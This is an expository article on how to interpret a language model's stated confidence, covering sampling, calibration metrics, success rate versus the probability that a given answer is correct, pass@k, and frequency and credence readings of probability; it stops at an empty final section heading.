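# Reading a language model's stated confidence as its probability of answering correctly

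## Stated confidence, sampling and calibration

A large language model is a program that produces text, and people often use one to answer questions. The model can also write how likely its answer is to be correct. This estimate is its stated confidence, which most of the literature calls "verbalised confidence". *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model with 7 billion weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. When asked what type of voice the singer Bessie Smith had, the model reasoned in writing for a paragraph, correctly answered "contralto", and put its probability of being correct at 0.80.

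The 80% could mean several things. The facts about Bessie Smith's voice are fixed, but the model's output can vary each time it is asked about them. The 80% may estimate the share of answers that would be correct if the same model answered the question a hundred times. It may instead be the probability that this one answer is correct, given the reasoning that led to it. It may also be little more than a phrase picked up from how people write when they feel fairly sure. The same model had written 0.20 for the same question before it started to reason, and whether the two numbers conflict depends on what each one describes.

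### How a model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. In sampling, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end.

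A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The software divides every score by the temperature before it computes the probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as above. At 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95. At 10, the four words are almost equally probable. At 0, the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

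Sampling is the main reason the same question can get different answers. Each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one, so an early draw can change the rest of the reasoning. Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which a model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differed because the server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Rounding makes the sums differ very slightly, which is occasionally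 enough to change the top token. When the company's engineers removed this dependence on batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

In reinforcement learning terms, a language model's policy is its probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and a rollout is one complete response sampled from that policy, including any reasoning. The model's weights, the decoding settings (such as temperature), the instructions that precede the question and any tools the model can use together determine the policy. Each rollout's answer is either correct or incorrect, and the policy's success rate on a question is the probability that a rollout contains a correct answer.

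An answer is "correct" here if a grader, the procedure for checking answers, accepts it. A program can grade multiple-choice questions by comparing letters. Open questions are harder to grade because "contralto" and "she was a contralto" should both pass. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) gave a second language model the question, the reference answer and the new answer, and asked whether the two answers meant the same. They needed the stronger GPT-4 for trivia questions because GPT-3.5 disagreed too often with a human evaluator on those questions.

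How overconfident a model looks can depend a good deal on how its answers are graded. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, graded the same answers by two rules across 15 combinations of model and question set. Average accuracy was 49.3% under a lenient rule, which accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it, and 38.7% under exact matching. The stated confidences were the same under both rules, so the models looked more overconfident under exact matching.

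### Ways of asking for the number

The simplest method is to ask the model for a probability along with its answer. One prompt from Tian and colleagues requests a best guess and "the probability that it is correct", from 0.0 to 1.0, with no other words. In their two-stage version, the model first gives only its answer, and a second message then asks for the probability. On the trivia set TriviaQA, GPT-3.5's calibration error (roughly, the distance between confidence and accuracy) was 0.068 with the first method and 0.131 with the second. Tian and colleagues also tried asking for several guesses, each with its own probability. On a set of science exam questions, asking for four guesses instead of one lowered GPT-3.5's calibration error from 0.234 to 0.065.

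Another variant makes the second request in a separate chat. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, showed the model a question and a "possible answer", without the conversation in which the model had produced it, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They reasoned that people often find other people's mistakes more easily than their own.

A model can also be asked for its confidence before it answers. Finlay and colleagues trained their models to write one confidence number before the reasoning and answer, and another afterwards. Pre-answer confidence can depend only on the question, while post-answer confidence can also depend on everything the model has written by then. On a question about Bessie Smith's voice, confidence rose from 0.20 to 0.80. On a question about the founding year of San Eduardo, a municipality in Colombia, it fell from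 0.80 to 0.30 after the model failed to recall a date and settled on 1730, which is wrong.

Finally, the model can choose a label instead of a number. Tian and colleagues offered a list that ran from "Almost certain" through "Likely" to "Almost no chance", and assigned each label a probability in two ways. One used a survey in which 123 people put numbers to such phrases. The other used a separate batch of questions and counted how often answers with a given label were correct. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the survey values gave a calibration error of 0.241 and the counted values 0.082. But the counted values are accuracies that the researchers measured, so the model only sorts its answers into groups.

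### Calibration and its measures

A model is calibrated if, for each confidence level p, a share p of the answers it gives with that confidence are correct. For example, eight in ten of the answers it marks 80% should be right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single answer marked 80%, right or wrong, does not show whether the model is calibrated.

Researchers use several scores to measure how good a set of stated confidences is:

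- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin it takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and it averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Zero is best.
- The Brier score is the average of (p − c)², where p is the confidence and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better.
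- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose a model answers five easy questions and five hard ones. It gets four of the easy ones and two of the hard ones right, so its accuracy is 60%. The table gives scores for three ways the model could state its confidence in these answers.

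| Stated confidence | Easy questions (4 of 5 correct) | Hard questions (2 of 5 correct) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varies with the question | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Always the average accuracy | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Always high | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

In the first row, answers marked 0.9 are right 80% of the time and answers marked 0.3 are right 40% of the time. Stated confidence differs from accuracy by 0.1 in both groups, so the ECE is 0.1. To compute AUROC, each of the six correct answers is paired with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10. Counting each tie as half gives 17 out of 24, or 0.71.

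The model in the second row always states its average accuracy, 0.6. All its answers fall into a single bin where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is exactly zero. But every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, and its stated confidence doesn't help anyone decide which of the ten answers to check.

The Brier score does rank the first row above the second. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the reported probability equals the true one. If an answer has a true probability q of being correct and the model reports r, the expected penalty is q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r², which equals (r − q)² + q(1 − q). The report affects only the first term, which is zero only when r = q. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, because it can also be zero when the reports differ from the true probabilities.

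This happens outside toy examples. Finlay and colleagues compared several ways of training a model with 30 billion weights to state its confidence on mathematics problems. One of them, CoCA-lite, produced an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.508. The model got 82.8% of the answers right. Its Brier score was 0.143, and it would have been 0.142 if the model had stated 0.828 every time. Their own method had almost the same ECE, 0.022, but an AUROC of 0.797, so ECE alone would hardly separate the two.

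A stated confidence can do well on all three scores without carrying any information about the particular answer it accompanies, if the questions differ enough in difficulty. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions of random difficulty with ten answers each. Always stating 0.5, the overall average, gave an ECE of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50. A second rule stated the exact success rate of each question, regardless of which answer the simulated model had given, and its scores were 0.01, 0.17 and 0.83.

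### Early work on asking for confidence

The first studies tested models that are now several generations old. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic questions to state its confidence after each answer, as a percentage or a word. The training label was GPT-3's own accuracy on that type of question, so an easy multiplication could receive a low label because most questions of its type were hard. On new questions with several correct answers, the Brier score was 0.22, against 0.34 for a constant guess, but on multiplication and division it was no better than the constant. The following year, Tian and colleagues prompted chat models to state their confidence, without this training. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude, the stated numbers were often better calibrated than probabilities estimated from ten sampled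 answers. The models that Xiong and colleagues prompted, however, mostly stated values between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, and were right much less often than that.

Later work has improved calibration, largely by training the stated number directly. In experiments by Finlay and colleagues, such training cut the 7-billion-weight model's ECE on unseen mathematics problems from 0.208 to 0.028. The improvement carried over only partly to SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, about 5% of which the model answered correctly. Its ECE there fell from 0.720 to 0.296, which is still large.

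A researcher can measure the model's confidence in "contralto" in at least three ways. Stated confidence is the probability of being correct that the model writes in its response, here 0.80. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the text "contralto" coming next. Agreement rate is the share of sampled answers that mean the same as "contralto", whether or not contralto is correct.

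## Success rate on the question and correctness of the answer given

A stated confidence of 80% could describe the model's success rate on the question or the probability that this particular answer is correct. Finlay and colleagues define both formally. Here x is the question, z is the reasoning, y is the answer, and c is the grade (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). The vertical bar means "given".

- The success rate is s = P(c = 1 | x), where the probability runs over responses sampled from the current policy.
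- The answer-level probability is a = P(c = 1 | x, z, y), for one particular reasoning and answer.

The success rate is the same for every rollout on a question, but the answer-level probability can differ between rollouts. Someone with the reference answer would put the answer-level probability at 0 or 1, so it has to be the probability that the answer is correct given only the question and the response.

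A model's success rate on a question can differ widely from the probability that a particular answer it gives is correct. In a mathematics problem from Finlay and colleagues, one person catches the flu, 196 people have it after two rounds of infection, and the task is to find how many people each person infected per round. Before reasoning, the model put its chance of being correct at 0.80. It then set up the equation 1 + x + x² = 196, found that 13 gives 183 and 14 gives 211, guessed 14, and lowered its confidence to 0.30. The right equation is (1 + x)² = 196, so the answer is 13. The model may well solve this problem in 80% of its attempts, but in this attempt it reached an equation with no whole-number solution, which is good evidence of a mistake. Both numbers could therefore be reasonable, 0.80 as an estimate of the success rate and 0.30 as the probability that this answer was correct.

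### Estimating a success rate by sampling

Researchers estimate the success rate, s, because they cannot list every response a model might write. They sample N rollouts on the same question, grade each one 1 if correct and 0 if not, and take the share that are correct. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) do this in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* for medical diagnoses and multi-step factual questions, keeping the answering model fixed throughout. Each grade is 1 with probability s, so the estimate is unbiased for any N, but it can be very noisy. Its variance is the variance of a single grade divided by N, as Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. A single grade has variance s(1 − s), so the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/N).

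If the true success rate is 0.5, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.18 with 8 rollouts, 0.09 with 32 (the number Finlay and colleagues sampled per question in training) and 0.05 with 100. Eight rollouts therefore give a fairly poor estimate for one question. At this true rate, about 29% of batches of eight will give an estimate of 0.25 or lower, or 0.75 or higher. Eight failures in a row do not prove that the success rate is near zero, since a policy with a success rate of 0.3 produces them about 6% of the time. Checking a stated confidence of 80% on one question to within 0.05, at two standard errors, takes 256 rollouts.

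Checking calibration requires far fewer answers per question because it pools questions. Even one graded answer is an unbiased estimate of the success rate on its question, and the errors largely cancel over many questions. For 1,000 questions with a stated confidence of 80% and one answer each, the standard error of the overall accuracy is about 0.013. Finlay and colleagues accordingly sampled only three responses per question in most of their tests. Such tests measure how often the answers in a group are correct, but they leave the success rate on any single question largely unknown.

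### Confidence before answering and average confidence afterwards

Suppose a policy answers a question correctly in 60% of its rollouts. Before answering, a well-informed model would state a confidence of 0.6. After answering, it can better judge whether that particular answer is correct, because some responses contain signs of error, like the flu equation. The table sorts 100 rollouts on this question by calibrated confidence after answering.

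| Post-answer confidence | Rollouts | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Confidence averages 0.8 over the 60 correct answers and 0.3 over the 40 wrong ones. The average over all rollouts is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is the success rate. The 0.8 and 0.3 have to be averages. If the model wrote exactly 0.8 after every correct answer and exactly 0.3 after every wrong one, all the answers marked 0.8 would be correct, and a calibrated model would have marked them 1.0. The extra information also improves the Brier score on this question, from 0.24 for always stating 0.6 to 0.12 for stating the values in the table.

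The agreement with 0.6 is no accident of these numbers. To average the answer-level probability over rollouts, multiply each response's probability of occurring by its probability of being correct, and add up the products:

Σ P(z, y | x) · P(c = 1 | x, z, y) = P(c = 1 | x) = s

The probability that a model writes a particular response, multiplied by the probability that this response is correct, is the probability that both happen. Adding these products over all possible responses gives the model's success rate on the question. So if a model's pre-answer confidence equals its success rate, and its post-answer confidence equals the probability that the answer given is correct, the post-answer confidence must average to the pre-answer confidence over repeated attempts. Reasoning may raise or lower confidence on a given attempt, but if accurate post-answer confidence is higher on average, the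 pre-answer confidence was too low.

A model can meet this condition even if it is more confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones. In the 60% example, a model that stated 0.4 after every correct answer and 0.9 after every wrong one would still average 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.6. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) encounter a milder form of this problem in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, where they train a model's confidence towards a mixture of the individual response's grade and the average grade of a group of responses to the same question. They prove that the best confidence for this mixture lies between the answer-level probability and the success rate, and that it averages to the success rate whatever the proportions. With an equal mixture and groups of eight, the best confidence would be 0.77 for the top row of the table and 0.32 for the bottom row, although 90% and 10% of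 those answers are correct. Fan and colleagues therefore caution that agreement on average does not in general imply calibration.

A gap between pre-answer confidence and average post-answer confidence is more informative than agreement. If they differ by 0.3, at least one of them must differ from the success rate by 0.15 or more. A researcher can establish this without reference answers, but needs graded answers to tell which number is wrong.

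The test has to allow for a model that cannot predict its success rate on each question. If two questions look equally hard to the model but its success rates on them are 0.9 and 0.1, it might reasonably state 0.5 for both. After reasoning, its confidence might average 0.8 on the first question and 0.2 on the second. Neither average matches 0.5, but the model has made no avoidable mistake, and the two gaps cancel. The fair test is therefore whether the model's confidence after reasoning averages 0.5 over all the questions on which it stated 0.5 beforehand.

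Statisticians call this the martingale property. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used it to test how language models change their beliefs while reasoning about forecasts, contested opinions and the acceptance of academic papers. A second model read the reasoning and scored the belief expressed at the start and at the end. They then tested whether the starting belief predicted the direction of the change, which it should not. Across models, prompts and subjects, beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned, which violates the property. Where the true outcomes were known, forecasts were less accurate when this tendency was stronger. These beliefs were about the claim under discussion, such as whether an event would happen, and not about the model's chance of answering correctly. The score also measures only the slope of the relationship between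 the starting belief and the change, so it would be zero if every belief fell by 0.2, even though that would badly violate the martingale property.

Finlay and colleagues published figures that allow a more direct check. The table below covers their two trained models, which have 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. It combines each model's average confidence on correct responses with its average confidence on incorrect ones, weighted by accuracy. BigMathDigits contains mathematics problems with numerical answers, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

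| Model | Question set | Average pre-answer confidence | Average post-answer confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | BigMathDigits | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 7 billion | GPQA | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 7 billion | TriviaQA | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 7 billion | SimpleQA | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 30 billion | BigMathDigits | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 30 billion | GPQA | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
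| 30 billion | TriviaQA | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 30 billion | SimpleQA | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The smaller model comes close to meeting the condition on mathematics and SimpleQA. On mathematics, its two confidences and its accuracy nearly agree, but on SimpleQA both confidences are about seven times its accuracy. The larger model fails the condition on all four sets. Its pre-answer confidence stays around 0.9 whether it gets 82% or 5% of the answers right, so that confidence can hardly be its success rate. Its post-answer confidence is much closer to its accuracy on mathematics and GPQA. These figures are averages over whole question sets, so even where they match closely, errors on individual questions could be cancelling out.

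### Which probability the usual prompt asks for

Most prompts ask about an answer that the model has already given. The prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asks for an integer from 0 to 100 "based on how likely your answer is to be correct". Another, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), repeats the model's previous answer and asks "how likely the answer above is to be correct". Taken literally, both ask for the probability that the given answer is correct, rather than the model's success rate on the question.

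A prompt for the success rate has to come before the answer and ask how likely an attempt is to succeed. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used one prompt for the success rate and another for the correctness of the answer given. The first showed only the question, told the model not to solve it, and asked for its "likelihood of solving correctly". The second showed the question with the model's answer and asked for "the probability your answer is correct".

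Someone who reads a reply to the usual prompt as a success rate must therefore also assume that the number would have been about the same whichever response the model wrote. This assumption fails badly in the 60% example, where a single post-answer number would be 0.9, 0.6 or 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.35 around the success rate. A reader who wanted the success rate could sample many responses and average their stated confidences, but only if those confidences were calibrated.

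The two probabilities are equal when the reasoning and the answer give no new information about correctness. If a model doesn't know which of four options is right and picks one at random, its success rate is 0.25, and the probability that its answer is correct is still 0.25 after seeing that it picked C. Quick factual recall may come close to this case, but a long calculation leaves more to inspect, such as a check that worked or a result that matches none of the options.

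Kale's measurements partly fit this pattern. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.500 before answering, no better than guessing, and 0.791 afterwards. On TriviaQA it rose only from 0.656 to 0.703. On logic puzzles, however, the model's AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695 and its ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472, so the extra information made its stated confidence worse. GPT-5.4's ECE on the same puzzles improved from 0.483 to 0.286. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026), a second study, covered nine question sets and seven models. After answering, stated confidence again improved most on mathematics and less on factual recall.

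Kale ran both studies at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same response every time. Its success rate on each question is therefore close to 0 or 1, and practically equal to the correctness of the answer it gives. The model's estimates of the two probabilities still differ, because an estimate made before answering can't yet draw on the model's reasoning.

Calibration cannot show whether a model is stating its success rate on the question or the probability that the answer it gave is correct, because a model that always stated either one exactly would be perfectly calibrated. To tell them apart, researchers compare responses to the same question, since the success rate is the same for all of them. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. All ten responses to the first question get a score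 of 1, and nine are correct. All ten responses to the second get a score of 0, and one is correct. Across all twenty responses the AUROC is 0.9, because the score separates the easy question from the hard one. Within each question the AUROC is 0.5, because the score does not help identify the correct responses.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models give correct responses higher confidence than wrong responses to the same question. It covered nine open models and four sets of reasoning questions, with 30 responses per question. When the models rated their own responses from 0 to 100, the correct response got the higher rating in 56.1% of pairs of one correct and one wrong response, where guessing would give 50%. The ratings therefore carried little information about whether a particular response was right, even though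 the prompt asked about that response. This makes it more plausible than the prompt's wording suggests that these models' stated confidence reflects their success rate on the question, but does not establish it. A rating that barely depends on the response could track the success rate, or it could be a habitual "90" that tracks neither the success rate nor the probability that the given answer is correct.

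### Question difficulty and repeated attempts

A success rate belongs to a policy and a question together, so it does not measure how hard the question is in itself. Before their confidence training, the two models that Finlay and colleagues tested answered these shares of two question sets correctly:

| Model | GPQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 35.7% | 62.9% |
| 30 billion weights | 54.0% | 52.6% |

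GPQA is much harder than TriviaQA for the smaller model and slightly easier for the larger one. Researchers often use one model's success rate as a stand-in for difficulty. Finlay and colleagues chose training problems that a different model, LLaMA-8B, solved at most 70% of the time, so "hard" there means hard for LLaMA-8B. The same model's success rate can also change with a different temperature, new tools or more evidence. A model that rates a question as easy because most people could answer it has therefore not estimated its own success rate.

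Nor is the success rate the chance of solving the problem eventually. Researchers write pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give the formula for a single question:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

When k = 1, pass@k is the success rate, s. If attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, all k fail with probability (1 − s)^k. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which the model learns from earlier attempts, such as repairing code after seeing an error message. A model with a success rate of 0.6 has a 99% chance of at least one correct answer in five attempts, and a model with a success rate of 0.05 has a 64% chance in twenty. If the first model gave its confidence as "99%" based on five attempts, it would be right about pass@5 but far too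 confident about its next answer. Kale asked for the "likelihood of solving correctly" without specifying the number of attempts, but the procedure allowed only one.

Estimating pass@k from a few rollouts takes some care. Putting the observed share of correct answers into the formula gives a value that is too low on average. If b rollouts contain m correct ones, the unbiased estimate is the probability that k rollouts drawn from the b without replacement include at least one correct answer:

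1 − C(b − m, k) / C(b, k)

C(b, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from b. With 2 correct rollouts out of 8 and k = 4, this gives 0.79, compared with 0.68 from the simple formula. The method needs at least k rollouts on each question.

The formula also fails when applied to the average success rate of a whole question set. Taubenfeld and colleagues describe an imaginary model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. If the set is half easy and half hard, the average success rate is 50%, and the formula would give a 97% chance of at least one correct answer in five attempts. The true figure is about 61%, because in five attempts the model solves nearly every easy question but only 23% of the hard ones.

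## Frequency or degree of belief

"Contralto" is the right answer to the question about Bessie Smith's voice, and it was right before anyone graded it, so it is not obvious what a probability of 0.80 could measure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) raise this difficulty in a footnote to *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They train a model with a reward that depends on both its answer and its stated confidence, and their main theorem treats the correctness of an answer as a random event with some probability. In the footnote, they concede that once the model has answered, the grade is already determined, so the objective probability that the answer is correct is either 0 or 1. They reply that a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain.

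A stated confidence of 80% can be read as a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, or as a frequency, meaning that 80 in 100 similar answers are correct. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Dawid calls an account of probability "groupist" if it starts from groups of cases and "individualist" if it starts from the single case. Most people have no settled view of which they mean. Dawid cites a survey by Gigerenzer and colleagues, who asked pedestrians in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Several people in New York and Berlin thought it meant that three in ten meteorologists expected rain. Meteorologists usually mean that when conditions are like today's, it rains the next day in three cases out of ten, which is a frequency.

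The 0-or-1 objection also applies to the success rate. Software usually draws tokens using pseudo-random numbers, so someone who knew those numbers could in principle predict the model's next answer. Dawid describes the same problem for a coin toss, which might become predictable given enough detail about the molecules in the thumb, the coin and the air. The probability of heads would then become 0 or 1. He is inclined to call this a category error, because nobody who speaks of the probability of heads means to include that much detail. Any probability between 0 and 1 leaves out some facts, such as the random draws for the success rate and the reference answer for the answer-level probability.

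### Repeated attempts and different questions

Someone who reads a stated confidence of 60% as a frequency has to decide what to count. They can measure how often the model is right over repeated attempts at the same question, which gives its success rate on that question, or over different questions on which it stated 60%, as a calibration test does. These two frequencies can differ a great deal.

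Suppose a model answers 100 questions once each and states 60% confidence every time. Its success rate is 100% on each question in one half and 20% on each question in the other. It should get about 50 + 10 = 60 answers right, so its calibration is perfect. Yet its stated confidence differs from its success rate by 40 percentage points on every question, too low in the first half and too high in the second.

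Repeating a single hard question would quickly expose the problem, because the model has less than a 1% chance of answering correctly six or more times in ten attempts. Repeating the whole test would not expose it, because the model would again get about 60 questions right. If the model instead stated its success rate on each question, it would be just as well calibrated, but its Brier score would improve from 0.24 to 0.08 and its AUROC from 0.50 to 0.92.

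Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its average accuracy on each type of arithmetic problem, so its confidence was meant to match a frequency across questions. If such a model is well calibrated, 60% of the answers it marks 60% are right, but it would not necessarily answer a particular question correctly in 60 of 100 attempts.

### The reference class problem

The reference class is the set of cases used to calculate a frequency. A single case belongs to many reference classes, and the frequency usually differs between them, so anyone who wants a probability for that case has to choose a class. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, traces it to John Venn and Hans Reichenbach.

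Dawid illustrates the problem with a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the share of his other exams that he fails, or the share of other students who fail statistics. If students may repeat an exam as often as they like, it could also be the share of Karl's own attempts at statistics that end in failure. Each of these frequencies is a sensible estimate for someone who knows nothing else, and they will typically differ. Each has a counterpart for a language model:

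| What to count | For Karl | For a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Same candidate, other tasks | His failures in other exams | Its accuracy on other questions |
| Same task, other candidates | Other students' failures in statistics | Other models' accuracy on this question |
| Same candidate, same task | His failures in repeated attempts at statistics | Its failures in repeated rollouts on this question |

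Dawid finds a problem with applying the last row to people, although it looks like the best choice. Karl may lose confidence whenever he fails and gain it whenever he passes. Dawid models this with an urn that starts with one red ball for success and one green ball for failure. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. The chance of red on the first draw is one half, but the share of red draws over a long series can settle anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on early luck. The attempts themselves partly determine the long-run frequency, so it is a poor measure of Karl's risk on his first attempt.

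This difficulty mostly does not arise with language models. As long as the weights and the prompt stay the same, every rollout starts from the same state, and an earlier failure has no effect on the next attempt. Most events that people assign individual probabilities to do not repeat. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) gives the example of a woman's risk of dying within twelve months, which nobody can measure directly because she lives through those months only once. But a researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times, so the model's success rate is an unusually well-defined individual probability. This is an advantage of the frequency reading.

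Confidence is harder to read as a frequency for a single answer, because the answer belongs to many classes and the frequency of correct answers can differ between them. Suppose a model correctly answers a question about music with "contralto" and marks the answer 80%. The class could be all answers the model marks 80%, all such answers about music, or all answers of "contralto" to the same question. Every answer in the last class is correct, so the frequency there is 1. Dawid describes the same problem with the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. An insurer can match Sam with others of his age, sex and smoking habits, but each further detail shrinks the group, until only Sam remains.

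Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the reference class problem affects every account of probability that is supposed to guide what people believe. This includes accounts based on credence, even though a person can hold a belief about one case without counting anything. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) applies this argument to the proposal that probabilities for single cases are simply credences. Calling them credences leaves open which objective facts ought to constrain them. If a model's 80% is based on how often it has been right before, there is still a question of which past answers to count.

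Hu applies this to calibrated risk scores for people, such as the risk of committing another crime. Many writers on fairness hold that if a score is calibrated within each racial group, it "means the same thing" for individuals in different groups. Hu objects that every person belongs to many groups, and that calibration in one does not guarantee it in another. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group, because for any other predictor one can form a group of only the people it was wrong about, and its scores will not be calibrated there. Similarly, in the example of 100 questions above, the 60% is calibrated over the whole set but not among the easy or the hard questions.

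Dawid proposes a less demanding standard, which tests single-case forecasts on every subset that the forecaster's information could pick out in advance. Suppose it rains every other day and a forecaster always announces 50%. The forecasts are calibrated overall, but they fail on the days that follow a dry day, and the forecaster could have known which days those were. Hu's group of errors does not count against a forecaster under this standard, because nobody can identify its members before the outcomes are known. Dawid reports a proof that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass all such tests, their forecasts must come ever closer together. So frequencies can almost determine a single-case probability, but only relative to a body of information, and usually nobody can compute the value.

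This fits the answer-level probability well, because that probability is defined relative to the question, the reasoning and the answer. A predictor that could also search the web might assign a different probability to the same answer without either being mistaken. The large number of answers a model gives also helps with the reference class problem. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions together, although they cannot solve it for a single case.

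### The case for credence

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, give the credence reading an exact form. They imagine a set of possible worlds, each with one correct answer to every question. The actual answer does not vary, but the model is uncertain which of the worlds it is in. Its confidence in answer y to question x is the total probability of the worlds where y is correct:

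c(x, y) = P(Aₓ = y)

Aₓ stands for the correct answer to x, which differs between possible worlds. A model might give a probability of 0.5 to the worlds in which Bessie Smith was a contralto, 0.3 to those in which she was a mezzo-soprano and 0.2 to those in which she was a soprano. These sum to 1 because each world has exactly one correct answer. This also answers the 0-or-1 objection, because the probability describes the model's ignorance rather than randomness in the grading.

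A credence defined in this way can be far from the success rate. If only correct answers earn a reward, a rational agent with these credences will always say "contralto". Since Smith is a contralto, the agent's success rate is 1, although its credence in that answer is only 0.5. If Smith had been a soprano, the success rate would have been 0 with the same credence. To connect credences with sampled answers, Matta and colleagues must also assume that a model samples answers in proportion to its beliefs.

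They offer the definition as a standard for testing the numbers, without claiming that any model actually has such credences. They defend it with Frank Ramsey's argument about betting. If a model's confidence in an answer is 0.8, then $0.80 is a fair price for a contract that pays $1 if the answer is correct. If the prices of related contracts violate the laws of probability, someone can trade at those prices for a sure profit at the model's expense.

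In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that most researchers who attribute confidence to a model mean it literally. They reason that such statements look like descriptions of a model's state, and that researchers support them with measurements, which would make little sense if there were nothing to measure.

Keeling and Street then reject two alternative readings of talk about confidence. The first is that it is shorthand for next-token probabilities. But researchers also attribute to models confidence in claims about the world, such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The second is that it is shorthand for any useful number a model can produce. If so, researchers would want only good calibration. Many say they also want models to be honest about their internal states, and Lin and colleagues warn that a model could be calibrated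 by imitating a calibrated person.

This is good evidence about what researchers mean, but they could mean it literally and be wrong. Keeling and Street accept this and find the evidence that models have credences inconclusive. They set aside the models' own reports, because training on human text would lead a model to produce such reports whether or not it had credences. Better evidence comes from experiments in which a small separate network uses a language model's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true. These predictions are more accurate than chance, so the activity contains some information about truth. But that information may not work as a belief, and it need not include a number for the degree of confidence.

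Even if models do have credences, Keeling and Street doubt that stated confidence measures them. A model draws its stated number at random from several it could have written, so whether a single number matches its credence is partly luck. They consider repeating the request. If 100 replies cluster around 95%, the credence may be about 95%. However, the spread of replies depends on the temperature and other settings the user chooses, whereas a credence should belong to the model. Using the model's unaltered token probabilities would avoid this distortion, but there would still be no known mechanism to ensure that the replies reflect a credence.

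Random variation in the stated confidence seems to be the lesser problem. Damani and colleagues had their trained model reason several times about its uncertainty in the same answer and state its confidence each time. For most answers, the numbers varied little. The reports can therefore be stable, but this doesn't show that they express a degree of belief, because a model that wrote "95%" out of habit would also give stable reports.

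### Testing whether the numbers fit together

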